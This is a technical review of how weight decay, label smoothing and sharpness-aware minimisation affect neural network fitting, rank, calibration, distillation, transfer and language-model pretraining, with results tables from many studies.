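D'Angelo and colleagues argue that weight decay stops a network from endlessly lowering its cross-entropy loss by scaling up its outputs, which would make its gradients fade. With a large learning rate, the training loss then levels off above zero and the gradients stay noisy. They conjecture that this noise acts like an extra penalty on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. When they lower the learning rate at the end of training, the noise decreases and the training loss drops. On this account, weight decay limits how closely the network fits the training data for most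 of training, but lets it recover much of that fit late.

They have not proved the conjecture, but their measurements support it. On Tiny-ImageNet, combinations of learning rate η and weight decay λ with the same product ηλ gave similar test errors. Test error was lowest when the product was about 0.005, but their measure of the outputs' sensitivity fell steadily as the product increased, so test error must also depend on something other than sensitivity.

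In their abstract, they write that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in the conclusion they write "seldom". The weaker wording is easier to defend, because in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet runs without data augmentation, weight decay made the network fit the training data less closely and raised test accuracy, as an explicit regulariser should.

### Weight matrices of lower rank

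A network can also fit its training data perfectly with weight matrices of lower rank. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) show how SGD and weight decay together produce such matrices in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a matrix of rank 1, so the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B. Weight decay shrinks the contribution of old updates exponentially, so the weight matrix consists mostly of recent ones. If only the last n updates matter, the matrix is close to one of rank at most nB.

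To make "close" precise, they allow an error of ε relative to the size of the matrix. With their penalty of λ‖w‖², the rank is then at most about

B log(2/ε)/(2ηλ).

This limit is loose. For a network 10,000 units wide, with a batch size of B = 6, η = 0.1, λ = 0.008 and an allowed error of 30%, it gives a rank of about 7,100. With a more typical batch size of 128 and λ = 0.0005, it exceeds a million, so it does not constrain a layer of ordinary width.

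The experiments are more informative than the bound. Galanti and colleagues found that the average rank in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell with stronger weight decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches. Without weight decay, batch size had almost no effect on rank. In one comparison of networks that all fitted the training data perfectly, those with lower rank were somewhat more accurate on test data. However, they varied the rank by changing the batch size, which can affect generalisation in other ways. They describe the effect of low rank on generalisation as marginal.

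A transformer's attention layers multiply pairs of weight matrices directly, as in Kobayashi and colleagues' theory. The product of the "query" and "key" matrices determines which earlier words or image patches a layer uses, and the product of the "value" and "projection" matrices determines what it passes on from them. Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay significantly reduced the rank of both products. This sometimes made language models worse, and they saw advantages in setting the decay for attention layers separately.

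Han and colleagues revisited this with larger models. In language models with about a billion weights, the usual λ = 0.1 left both the query-key and value-projection products close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely changed that of the value-projection product. In a second family of models, the rank of the value-projection product held steady up to a decay of 1.0 and then collapsed, along with performance. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly reports that moderate decay lowers the rank while preserving the largest singular values, and that too much makes the weights collapse. So weight decay can remove much of a network's structure with little harm, as long as it isn't too strong.

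### Language models: fresh data and repeated data

Developers often train large language models on so much text that most of it is used only once, which leaves little opportunity to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no generalisation gap in this setting, even without weight decay. When they trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, decays of 0.1 and 0.3 gave a lower final training loss than no decay, which is the opposite of what the textbook account predicts. A model trained without weight decay reproduced the whole loss curve of the decayed runs when they adjusted its learning rate to match the effective learning rate of those runs (here η/‖w‖, because Adam-like optimisers depend less on the size of the gradient).

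The results differ when text is scarce and the model has to be trained on it many times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), tuning the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each model size.

| Weights in the model | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
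| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

Kim and colleagues found that their two largest models did best with 32 times the usual weight decay of 0.1. When they kept the decay at 0.1, the largest model had a higher validation loss than the model with 600 million weights. With tuned decay, validation loss fell steadily as the models grew. At the usual decay, training for more epochs eventually made the models overfit, so validation loss rose while training loss kept falling.

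Two studies found the same need for strong decay. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that a model with only 30 million weights needed a decay as high as 1.6 when it saw its data many times. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million weights on 100 million distinct tokens. Its validation loss fell from 3.88 with a decay of 0.1 to 3.42 with strong decay. But they also retuned the learning rate and number of epochs, so weight decay may not account for the whole improvement.

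Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, changed the decay while keeping the other training settings fixed. They model the validation loss as the loss expected if all the text were new, plus an overfitting term

P · R · N/U,

where N is the number of weights, U the number of distinct tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and P a constant that they fit to the results. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. It also had a cost. When the models saw each token only once, the stronger decay gave a higher loss at every computing budget.

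They then used a more detailed version of this formula to choose the best model size and number of epochs for each weight decay, and trained models with those settings. The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better.

| Distinct tokens | Computing budget (operations) | Perplexity, decay 0.1 | Perplexity, decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
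| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 18.16 | 16.63 |

With little computation per token, weak and strong weight decay perform about equally well. With more computation, strong decay is clearly better because the model can reuse its data more often before overfitting. At the largest compute budget for 250 million tokens, the formula gave an optimum of two epochs with weak decay and six with strong decay.

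This is the best evidence here for the textbook account in deep networks, because strong decay worsens the fit to new text and reduces overfitting on repeated text. But it doesn't isolate a loss of capacity, because changing λ also changes the effective learning rate. Kim and colleagues also saw signs of this with strong decay, when both training and validation loss fell slowly for most of the run and then dropped quickly near the end.

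How much weight decay worsens the loss on fresh text also varies between studies. Han and colleagues trained models on 20 tokens per parameter and got the lowest validation loss with decays between 0.5 and 1.0, rather than 0.1. At 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 was better than 0.3 or 1.0. The best strength therefore depends on the length of training and probably on other settings.

### Which kind of capacity falls?

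Weight decay reduces representational capacity only if we count the limit it puts on the weights' norm as part of the model, and only where rescaling the weights changes the function. How it affects effective capacity depends on its strength. At the strengths common in image classification, networks usually still reach zero training error, but strong enough decay stops any network from fitting its data.

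There is also some evidence that weight decay reduces what a network retains about its training examples. Han and colleagues found that the gap between validation loss and the finished model's loss on its training data shrank steadily as they increased the decay. They also cite earlier work in which weight decay made language models forget individual test questions seen in training. This evidence is indirect, since none of these studies computed memorisation scores.

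Weaker weight decay can be better when the predictions of many models are averaged. Kim and colleagues found that the best decay for each model in such an average was usually half as strong as for a model used alone, and the best number of epochs was twice as high. They suggest that models that overfit more may each learn different features of the data, which the average can then combine.

A model that fits its first dataset less closely can also learn better from the next one. Han and colleagues trained their models further on new tasks, such as answering medical questions. Before this further training, the models trained on 140 tokens per weight had a validation loss of 2.61 with a decay of 0.1 and 2.71 with a decay of 1.0. Afterwards, the model with the stronger decay did noticeably better on the new tasks.

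## How does label smoothing limit what a network fits?

Label smoothing changes a network's training targets, whereas weight decay acts on its weights. With smoothed targets, the best possible output for each training example is fairly confident instead of completely confident. This limits confidence but not training accuracy, because a network can match the smoothed target on every example and still rank every given label first, even when that label is wrong. However, the network's last layers retain less information about each example, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well.

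### The smoothed target

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. With ordinary "hard" targets, the labelled class should have probability 1 and every other class 0. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, replaced this with

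target for class k = (1 − α)·(1 if k is the label, otherwise 0) + α/K,

where K is the number of classes and α is the strength of the smoothing. They derived it from a kind of label dropout. Suppose we keep each label with probability 1 − α and otherwise draw a class at random, which may be the same one again. The smoothed target is the average over these draws.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's logit is the predicted probability minus the target. With a hard target, the gradient reaches zero only when the label's logit is infinitely far above the rest, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. Szegedy and colleagues expected this to cause overfitting and to make the network slow to adapt, because the gradient is bounded and a large gap therefore takes many steps to undo.

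With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. The predicted probabilities match these targets when the labelled class's logit exceeds every other logit by ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91, or about 4.51. The table shows the loss on one example for several sizes of this gap.

| Gap between logits | Probability of the label | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss |
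|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.797 | 0.977 |
| 4.51 | 0.910 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.723 |
| 12 | 0.99994 | 0.00006 | 1.080 |

With 10 classes and α = 0.1, the smoothed loss can't fall below about 0.50. It reaches this minimum when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by 4.51. Beyond that gap, the ordinary loss keeps falling but the smoothed loss rises, at a rate that approaches 0.09 per unit of gap. For K classes, the gap that minimises the smoothed loss is ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α), which for α = 0.1 is 6.8 with 100 classes and 9.1 with 1,000.

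In the original experiments, label smoothing with α = 0.1 slightly lowered an Inception network's error on ImageNet, from 23.1% to 22.8%.

### Every label can still come first

A classifier is right on a training example if it gives the label the highest probability, so 0.91 for the label against 0.01 for each other class is easily enough. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the label is correct, so a photograph of a dog labelled "airplane" has the same best logit gap as any other image, with "airplane" highest. Zhang and colleagues' construction can produce any outputs on n distinct examples, so we can produce this gap by applying it to each class's logit in turn. Smoothing therefore rules out no labelling of the data, although this alone doesn't show how easily training will reach a fit.

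A network trained with label smoothing still fits the training set when the labels are true. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019), image classifiers trained with smoothing had nearly perfect training accuracy.

At the smoothed optimum for ten classes, the ordinary training loss is 0.094, more than 25 times the loss that SAM reached in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's long CIFAR-10 runs. If "fitting" means driving this loss to zero, smoothing by design restricts it far more than SAM does, but neither method need restrict how many training examples the network labels correctly.

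Smoothing also gives cross-entropy a minimum at finite outputs, which it lacks with hard labels. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's argument that unnormalised SAM can stay at an exact fit under squared loss therefore applies to classifiers with smoothed labels.

A generalisation bound from Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, is consistent with the view that smoothing doesn't shrink the family of functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the smoothed loss on the training data differs from the expected smoothed loss by at most

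(2 + |α| − α)·C·R + (1 − α)·B·√(log(1/δ)/2n),

where R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, B is the range of the loss and C is a constant. For any α between 0 and 1, |α| − α is zero, so the complexity term is 2CR however strong the smoothing is. Setting α = 0.1 only takes 10% off the second term. The bound says little about the actual error of a deep network, since R is large for any family that can fit random labels.

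### Tighter clusters

Müller and colleagues studied how label smoothing affects the penultimate layer, whose features the final layer turns into logits. The final layer has a weight vector for each class, which they call a template, and a class's logit is high when the features are close to its template. Hard labels only require an example's features to be much closer to the template of its own class than to the other templates, while smoothed labels also require them to be equally far from all the others, because every wrong class has the same target.

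"When Does Label Smoothing Help?" took three classes at a time and projected their features onto the plane through the three classes' templates. The training examples of each class formed a broad cluster without smoothing, but a tight one with it, and the tight clusters lay at the corners of a regular triangle. This happened both for an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, where smoothing barely changed accuracy (86.8% to 86.7%), and for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.7%.

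The width of the clusters carried information. In an ImageNet network trained with hard labels, images of poodles varied continuously in how much they resembled a tench, a fish. With smoothing, this variation almost disappeared. Müller and colleagues also estimated how much the difference between two logits reveals about which of 600 training images the network was given. The estimate could range from 0 to log 600, about 6.4. It rose early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing, to slightly above log 2, about 0.69. At exactly log 2, the logits would reveal only the image's class. The estimate is rough because it treats the logits as normally distributed and uses only five random alterations of each image.

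A photograph has a high memorisation score if the network has learned a wrong label for it, even if its features sit in the same tight cluster as everything else with that label. Tight clusters under label smoothing therefore do not by themselves show that smoothing reduces memorisation.

### Distillation

The lost information matters in distillation, which trains a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". The teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes tell the student which classes an image resembles. On MNIST, Müller and colleagues compared two teachers:

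| Teacher's training | Teacher's test error | Student's test error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels and dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
| Label smoothing | 0.59% | 0.91% |

On CIFAR-10, label smoothing with α up to 0.6 improved a ResNet-56 teacher but produced a worse AlexNet student. The student did no better than one trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, disagreed. They pointed out that smoothing also moves the clusters of similar classes further apart, making those classes easier to distinguish, and concluded that it does not harm students. Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, traced the conflict to the temperature, a number that divides the logits before they become probabilities. At higher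 temperatures, a student of a smoothed teacher learns features that spread towards similar classes.

This fits the MNIST result, where Müller and colleagues used a squared loss that is equivalent to a high temperature. It doesn't obviously fit their CIFAR-10 result, because they kept the temperature at 1 for the smoothed teachers. Smoothing probably removes something useful to a student, but how much this matters depends on the settings.

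### Transfer to other tasks

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested whether the features remain useful for other images. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine loss functions. They then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on the penultimate-layer features for each of eight other datasets. Their measure of class separation is 0 if examples of one class are as spread out as the whole dataset, and 1 if each class collapses to a point.

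| | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Extra weight decay on the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| Class separation | 0.349 | 0.420 | 0.572 |
| Accuracy on car models, frozen features | 60.3% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Accuracy on food, frozen features | 74.6% | 72.7% | 70.6% |
| Average accuracy after retraining the whole network | 86.2% | 86.3% | 86.4% |

Label smoothing made frozen features worse on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues describe the features as overfitted to the training classes rather than the training examples. This means a network can generalise better to new images of a poodle while becoming less useful for telling cars apart.

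Extra weight decay on the final layer had the same effect, but stronger, so the two regularisers share a drawback that has little to do with fitting the training data. The damage is limited to the last few layers, which change a lot in retraining anyway, and it disappeared when the whole network was retrained. SAM's features had lower rank but transferred better in Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments, although these used different networks and datasets.

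### Wrong labels

In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) found that label smoothing is competitive with loss correction when some labels are wrong, even though they note that smoothing is equivalent to adding uniformly random label noise. Loss correction methods use the rates at which labels are flipped to undo the noise in the loss. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) summarises their explanation as smoothing partly correcting the labels and partly shrinking the weights, so some of the benefit may resemble that of weight decay. Lukasik and colleagues also found that training the teacher with label smoothing helps when distilling from noisy data, whereas Müller and colleagues found that it hurts distillation with clean data.

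Wei and colleagues showed that the benefit disappears when many labels are wrong. Suppose there are two classes and a fifth of the labels are flipped. Over many similar images of class A, the average hard target for A is 0.8. Smoothing with α = 0.2 changes the targets to 0.9 for the given label and 0.1 for the other class, which lowers the average for A to 0.74, further from the correct value of 1. Raising the average to 1 requires a negative α. At α = −2/3 the targets are 1.33 and −0.33, and the average is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1.

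More generally, if a share e of the labels is flipped and α* would be the best smoothing with clean labels, the best value is

α = (α* − 2e)/(1 − 2e).

The best smoothing strength becomes negative once e, the fraction of wrong labels, exceeds α*/2. If α* is 0.1, ordinary smoothing should therefore stop helping when more than 5% of the labels are wrong. In the paper's experiments on several benchmarks, the best strength did move from positive to negative as the noise increased.

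The theory concerns averages over the noise, but a large network can fit each example's own label. Negative smoothing pushes the network to do this, because no probability can reach a target of 1.33 and the gap between logits grows without limit. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend starting with ordinary cross-entropy and switching to negative smoothing later, when the network has learned mostly the clean examples.

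### Calibration and abstention

A network is well calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Expected calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, after grouping predictions by confidence. Large networks are usually overconfident, and label smoothing corrects much of this. In Müller and colleagues' tests, it reduced calibration error from 15.0% to 2.4% for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, and from 7.1% to 3.5% on ImageNet. Choosing a temperature after training did at least as well, reducing the error to 2.1% on CIFAR-100 and 2.2% on ImageNet.

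If a network is to abstain when unsure, its wrong answers must have lower confidence than its right ones. Only the order matters, and good calibration doesn't guarantee it. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, varied only α between training runs and found that smoothing consistently harms this ordering. On ImageNet, when they allowed only 1% of the answers given to be wrong, the smoothed networks had to abstain on almost every image.

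They also mixed ordinary ImageNet images with sketches of the same classes, and kept only the most confident 10% of each network's predictions (9,088 images). The table shows how many of those predictions were wrong.

| Smoothing α | ResNet-50 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 470 | 260 |
| 0.2 | 774 | 357 |
| 0.3 | 905 | 548 |

Xia and colleagues trained all the transformers with SAM, so SAM evidently doesn't prevent the harm.

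Their explanation starts from the difference between the smoothed and ordinary gradients. For the highest logit, this difference is

α(1 − P) − α/K,

where P is the probability that the prediction is wrong. It pushes the logit down. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the push is about 0.10 if the prediction is certainly right and about 0.05 if it has an even chance of being wrong. Smoothing therefore lowers the network's confidence most where confidence is justified. If the network fitted the smoothed version of the true probabilities perfectly, the order would not change, so the harm comes from examples it has learned less well. This is consistent with the large number of sketches among the errors.

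However, a smoothed network's logits still contain the information needed to abstain. At the same predicted probability, wrong answers tend to have a higher top logit than right ones. Dividing the logits by a measure of their overall size, and using the largest result as the confidence, recovered most of the lost performance. This change made little difference to networks trained on hard labels.

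### Language models

A language model predicts the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and label smoothing treats each token as a class. With 30,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct token's logit is about 12.5 above the others, but the target for the correct token is still about 0.90. Müller and colleagues point out that 30,000 templates can't all be equally far apart in a layer with 512 dimensions, so the geometry has to be different. In their translation model, smoothing improved calibration and translation quality but lowered the probability assigned to the correct text.

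Recent work uses smoothing mainly to control overconfidence after fine-tuning. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds that training models to follow instructions made them more overconfident in every language tested, even languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data, and proposes smoothing as a remedy. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) also considers smoothing for fine-tuning, and expresses it as ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty for deviating from equal probabilities. At α = 0.1, the penalty's weight is 0.11.

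*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that label smoothing preserves calibration during fine-tuning but does little for models with a large vocabulary and a small hidden layer. The architecture of these models already makes it hard for them to become overconfident, so smoothing has less to correct.

### SAM also lowers confidence

SAM uses hard labels unless someone adds smoothing, but it makes networks less overconfident too. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compared the methods on a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100:

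| | SGD | Label smoothing | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 13.03% | 2.31% | 1.27% |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue, λmax | 632 | 584 | 178 |

Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that calibration and flatness go together. The label smoothing result only weakly supports this, because smoothing seems to fix calibration with hardly any flattening. Its λmax is within the margin of error of SGD's, while its calibration error is less than a fifth of SGD's.

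On ImageNet, SAM lowered the calibration error of a ResNet-50 from 3.39% to 1.52%, and that of a small vision transformer from 9.72% to 1.76%. Adjusting a trained network's temperature is an easy way to get some of this improvement without SAM. After Tan and colleagues did this for each network, the ResNet-50 errors were 1.80% with SGD and 1.54% with SAM. The transformer errors differed more, at 3.66% without SAM and 1.66% with it.

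Their theory is less convincing than their experiments. Let p be the probability of the correct label at the current weights and p̃ the lower probability after SAM's perturbation. They prove that

−log p̃ ≥ −log p − λH(p) + H(p̃), with λ = (1 − p̃)/(1 − p),

where H is the entropy, which is largest when the probability is one half. Since λ is greater than 1, they conclude that minimising the left side also pushes H(p) up, and so discourages extreme confidence. But the right side is never larger than −log p, so the inequality follows from the plain fact that the perturbation raises the loss. With p = 0.95 and p̃ = 0.90, the left side is 0.105 and the right side is −0.02, a limit that no loss of this kind could violate. Minimising a quantity also doesn't necessarily minimise a lower bound on it.

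SAM also sets no fixed limit on confidence like the gap of 4.51. In a linear classifier that can separate the data, the best margin is infinite even with SAM. How much SAM lowers confidence in a deep network depends on ρ. As Tan and colleagues raised ρ from 0.02 to 0.2, prediction entropy kept increasing, but calibration error on CIFAR-10 fell and then rose, presumably because the networks had become underconfident.

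## How much does SAM help, alone and combined with the other two?

In image classification, SAM typically raises test accuracy by between a few tenths of a percentage point and three points. The gain can be much larger when a transformer is trained on ImageNet from scratch or when many training labels are wrong. Most of these experiments used weight decay in the runs with and without SAM, and some also used label smoothing, so they measure what SAM adds to the other methods, not which of the three is best. In language models the benefit is smaller and less certain.

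### The original tests

Foret and colleagues first tested SAM on CIFAR, using networks that other researchers had already tuned heavily. They gave the SGD runs twice as many epochs because SAM computes two gradients per step. With a WideResNet, SAM lowered the test error from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10.

SAM's gain depended on which other regularisers the network used. On CIFAR-100, SAM cut the error of a PyramidNet, a convolutional network that widens gradually from layer to layer, by 5.1 percentage points when the network was trained with only basic data augmentation. With ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs the layers during training, and AutoAugment, a learned set of image alterations, SAM lowered the error only from 10.6% to 10.3%. But SAM cut a WideResNet's error by 3.3 points even with AutoAugment, so its benefit does not always overlap this much with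 that of other regularisers.

The ImageNet tests used three ResNets of different depths. The table shows their error rates.

| Network | No SAM, 100 epochs | No SAM, 200 | No SAM, 400 | SAM, 100 epochs | SAM, 200 | SAM, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.9% | 22.3% | 22.3% | 22.5% | 21.4% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 21.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 19.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 20.9% | 19.2% | 18.5% | 18.4% |

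Foret and colleagues highlight the fall from 20.3% to 18.4% for ResNet-152. This compares 200 epochs without SAM to 400 epochs with it, and each SAM epoch takes about twice the computation, so the SAM run used about four times as much in total. A fairer comparison gives standard training twice as many epochs as SAM. In that comparison, 100 epochs of SAM beat 200 epochs of standard training for the two larger networks, but were slightly worse for ResNet-50.

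Longer training helped with SAM but often hurt without it. Going from 200 to 400 epochs lowered ResNet-101's error from 19.4% to 19.0% with SAM and raised it from 20.9% to 22.3% without it. Error after 200 epochs with SAM was 0.9 to 1.8 points lower than the best result without SAM at any training length.

All of these ImageNet runs, with and without SAM, used label smoothing of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001. The results therefore show that SAM helps when added to the other two methods together. They don't show how SAM alone would compare with label smoothing alone, or whether SAM would help more without the other two.

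SAM also helped when Foret and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained networks, though usually by less. For the largest, an EfficientNet trained on extra unlabelled images, SAM reduced error from 11.8% to 11.39% on ImageNet and from 4.07% to 3.92% on CIFAR-100.

### Training with wrong labels

SAM's largest gains in the original paper came on CIFAR-10 with wrong training labels. Foret and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 for 200 epochs and measured its accuracy on correctly labelled test images. They compared SAM with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and with published results for MentorMix, a more complex method designed for noisy labels.

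| Wrong labels | SGD | Mixup | SAM | MentorMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 93.4% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 70.2% | 77.9% | 81.0% |

With 80% wrong labels, SAM was 51.7 points more accurate than SGD, but plain SGD is a weak baseline because it had no protection against noise. SAM's 7.7-point lead over mixup is more informative. Foret and colleagues also trained a second network from scratch on the labels the first one predicted. This raised SAM's accuracy with 80% wrong labels to 79.9%, close to MentorMix's.

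SAM's results also depend on a well-chosen radius ρ and on stopping before the network starts to fit the wrong labels. Foret and colleagues chose ρ using correctly labelled validation images, which someone with a noisy dataset may not have. The experiment did not include label smoothing or vary the weight decay, so it does not compare the three methods.

### Vision transformers

SAM helped vision transformers much more than ResNets on ImageNet. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets Without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, trained both kinds of network and MLP-Mixers from scratch, with only random cropping and flipping as augmentation. Transformers usually did worse than ResNets in this setting because they have less built-in structure suited to images and need more data or stronger augmentation to make up for it.

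| | ResNet-152 | with SAM | ViT-B/16 | with SAM | Mixer-B/16 | with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.5% | 79.3% | 74.6% | 79.9% | 66.4% | 77.4% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 50.0% | 52.2% | 46.6% | 56.5% | 33.8% | 48.8% |
| Training loss | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Training loss after random changes to the weights | 2.39 | 2.16 | 6.66 | 0.96 | 7.78 | 1.01 |
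| Largest Hessian eigenvalue, λmax | 179.8 | 42.0 | 738.8 | 20.9 | 1,644.4 | 22.5 |

SAM added 5.3 points for the transformer, 11.0 for the Mixer and 0.8 for the ResNet. With SAM, the transformer overtook the ResNet. Doubling the baseline training to 600 epochs had no effect on the transformers and Mixers, so extra computation doesn't explain their gains.

Without SAM, the transformer and the Mixer had lower training losses than the ResNet but much higher curvature. SAM reduced the curvature, measured by λmax, by a factor of 35 for the transformer and 73 for the Mixer. The largest reductions were at the input. For the transformer's first layer, which turns image patches into features, the curvature fell from 300.4 to 3.8.

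SAM also made these networks fit their training data less closely, and the Mixer's training loss more than doubled. On CIFAR-10, however, the training loss was close to zero after long training with SAM. One likely reason for the difference is the radius, which was 0.2 for the transformer and 0.6 for the Mixer, compared with the usual default of 0.05. Chen and colleagues call the values in the table training error, but they are losses, so they don't measure how many training images each network got wrong.

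SAM also greatly reduced the share of active neurons in the Mixer's first few layers. It had a smaller effect in the transformer's first layer, and in most of the transformer's layers fewer than 10% of neurons were active anyway. The curvature with respect to an early layer's weights depends on signals that pass back through later neurons, and inactive neurons pass back very little. Chen and colleagues therefore credit the flatter loss partly to sparser activity, but they did not test this by making the neurons less active without SAM.

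SAM increased the length of the weight vector from 269 to 354 in the transformer and from 198 to 390 in the Mixer, whereas weight decay shrinks it. SAM therefore does not work by keeping the weights small, even though both methods can favour the same solution in a two-weight model.

SAM helped more when data was scarce. With a tenth of the ImageNet training images, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 32.8% to 46.1%. When Chen and colleagues pre-trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet, using SAM for the pre-training added only 1.4 points. They describe this shrinking benefit as a limitation of the method.

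### Switching the methods on and off

A direct test would train the same network with SAM, weight decay and label smoothing each on or off, which gives eight combinations. Each would be tuned and run with several random seeds. Such experiments are rare, and none of the studies described here includes all eight combinations.

Chen and colleagues come closest for SAM and weight decay. They trained the ViT-B/16 transformer at four decay strengths, with and without SAM.

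| Weight decay | Accuracy, no SAM | Accuracy, SAM | Training loss, no SAM | Training loss, SAM | Weight norm, no SAM | Weight norm, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74.2% | 79.9% | 0.51 | 0.69 | 340 | 461 |
| 0.3 | 74.6% | 79.9% | 0.65 | 0.82 | 269 | 354 |
| 0.4 | 74.7% | 79.4% | 0.77 | 0.85 | 237 | 301 |
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 78.7% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 212 | 260 |

These results are some of the best evidence on how SAM and weight decay differ. Without SAM, increasing the decay from 0.2 to 0.5 nearly doubled the training loss but hardly changed the accuracy. SAM raised accuracy by 4.3 to 5.7 points at every decay strength. At a decay of 0.5, the network trained with SAM had a lower training loss than the one trained without it (0.95 compared with 0.98) and was 4.3 points more accurate, so a looser fit to the training data can't explain SAM's gain there.

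SAM and weight decay also interact. Raising the decay from 0.2 to 0.4 increased accuracy by half a point without SAM but reduced it by half a point with SAM. The best decay strength for standard training was not the best for SAM, although the differences are small and the published table gives no margins of error. The table also has no runs without weight decay, so it shows the effect of changing the decay strength but not of removing it.

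Without SAM, the network became sharper as weight decay increased, with λmax rising from 507 at a decay of 0.2 to 2,252 at 0.5. The smaller weights may explain part of this rise. Where a normalisation layer makes the output independent of the weights' scale, dividing the weights by 1.6 multiplies the curvature by about 2.6. By the same reasoning, the larger weights under SAM could explain only a small part of its 35-fold reduction in curvature.

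There is less evidence on combining SAM with label smoothing. Xia and colleagues trained all their transformers with SAM, the calibration tests on a ResNet-56 never combined the two methods, and Foret and colleagues' ImageNet runs all used label smoothing.

Experiments with strong data augmentation show that the separate gains from SAM and other methods can't simply be added together. For ViT-B/16, Chen and colleagues found that SAM alone added 5.3 points, augmentation alone added 5.0, and both together added 6.9. For the Mixer, the corresponding gains were 11.0, 10.1 and 11.7. The gains from the two methods mostly overlapped, though the augmented runs also used different learning rates and weight decay strengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation. SAM could overlap with label smoothing in a similar way, since both reduce overconfidence, but that would need to be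 tested separately.

### Tuning the three together

The radius, the decay strength and the smoothing strength need tuning together because changing one can change the best value of another. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which makes a perturbation of fixed length larger relative to them. In Chen and colleagues' transformer, a radius of 0.2 is 0.043% of the weights' length at a decay of 0.2, but 0.077% at a decay of 0.5. Stronger decay therefore has some of the same effect as a larger radius when only the direction of the weights matters. Decay also changes the effective learning rate, so the learning rate needs tuning too.

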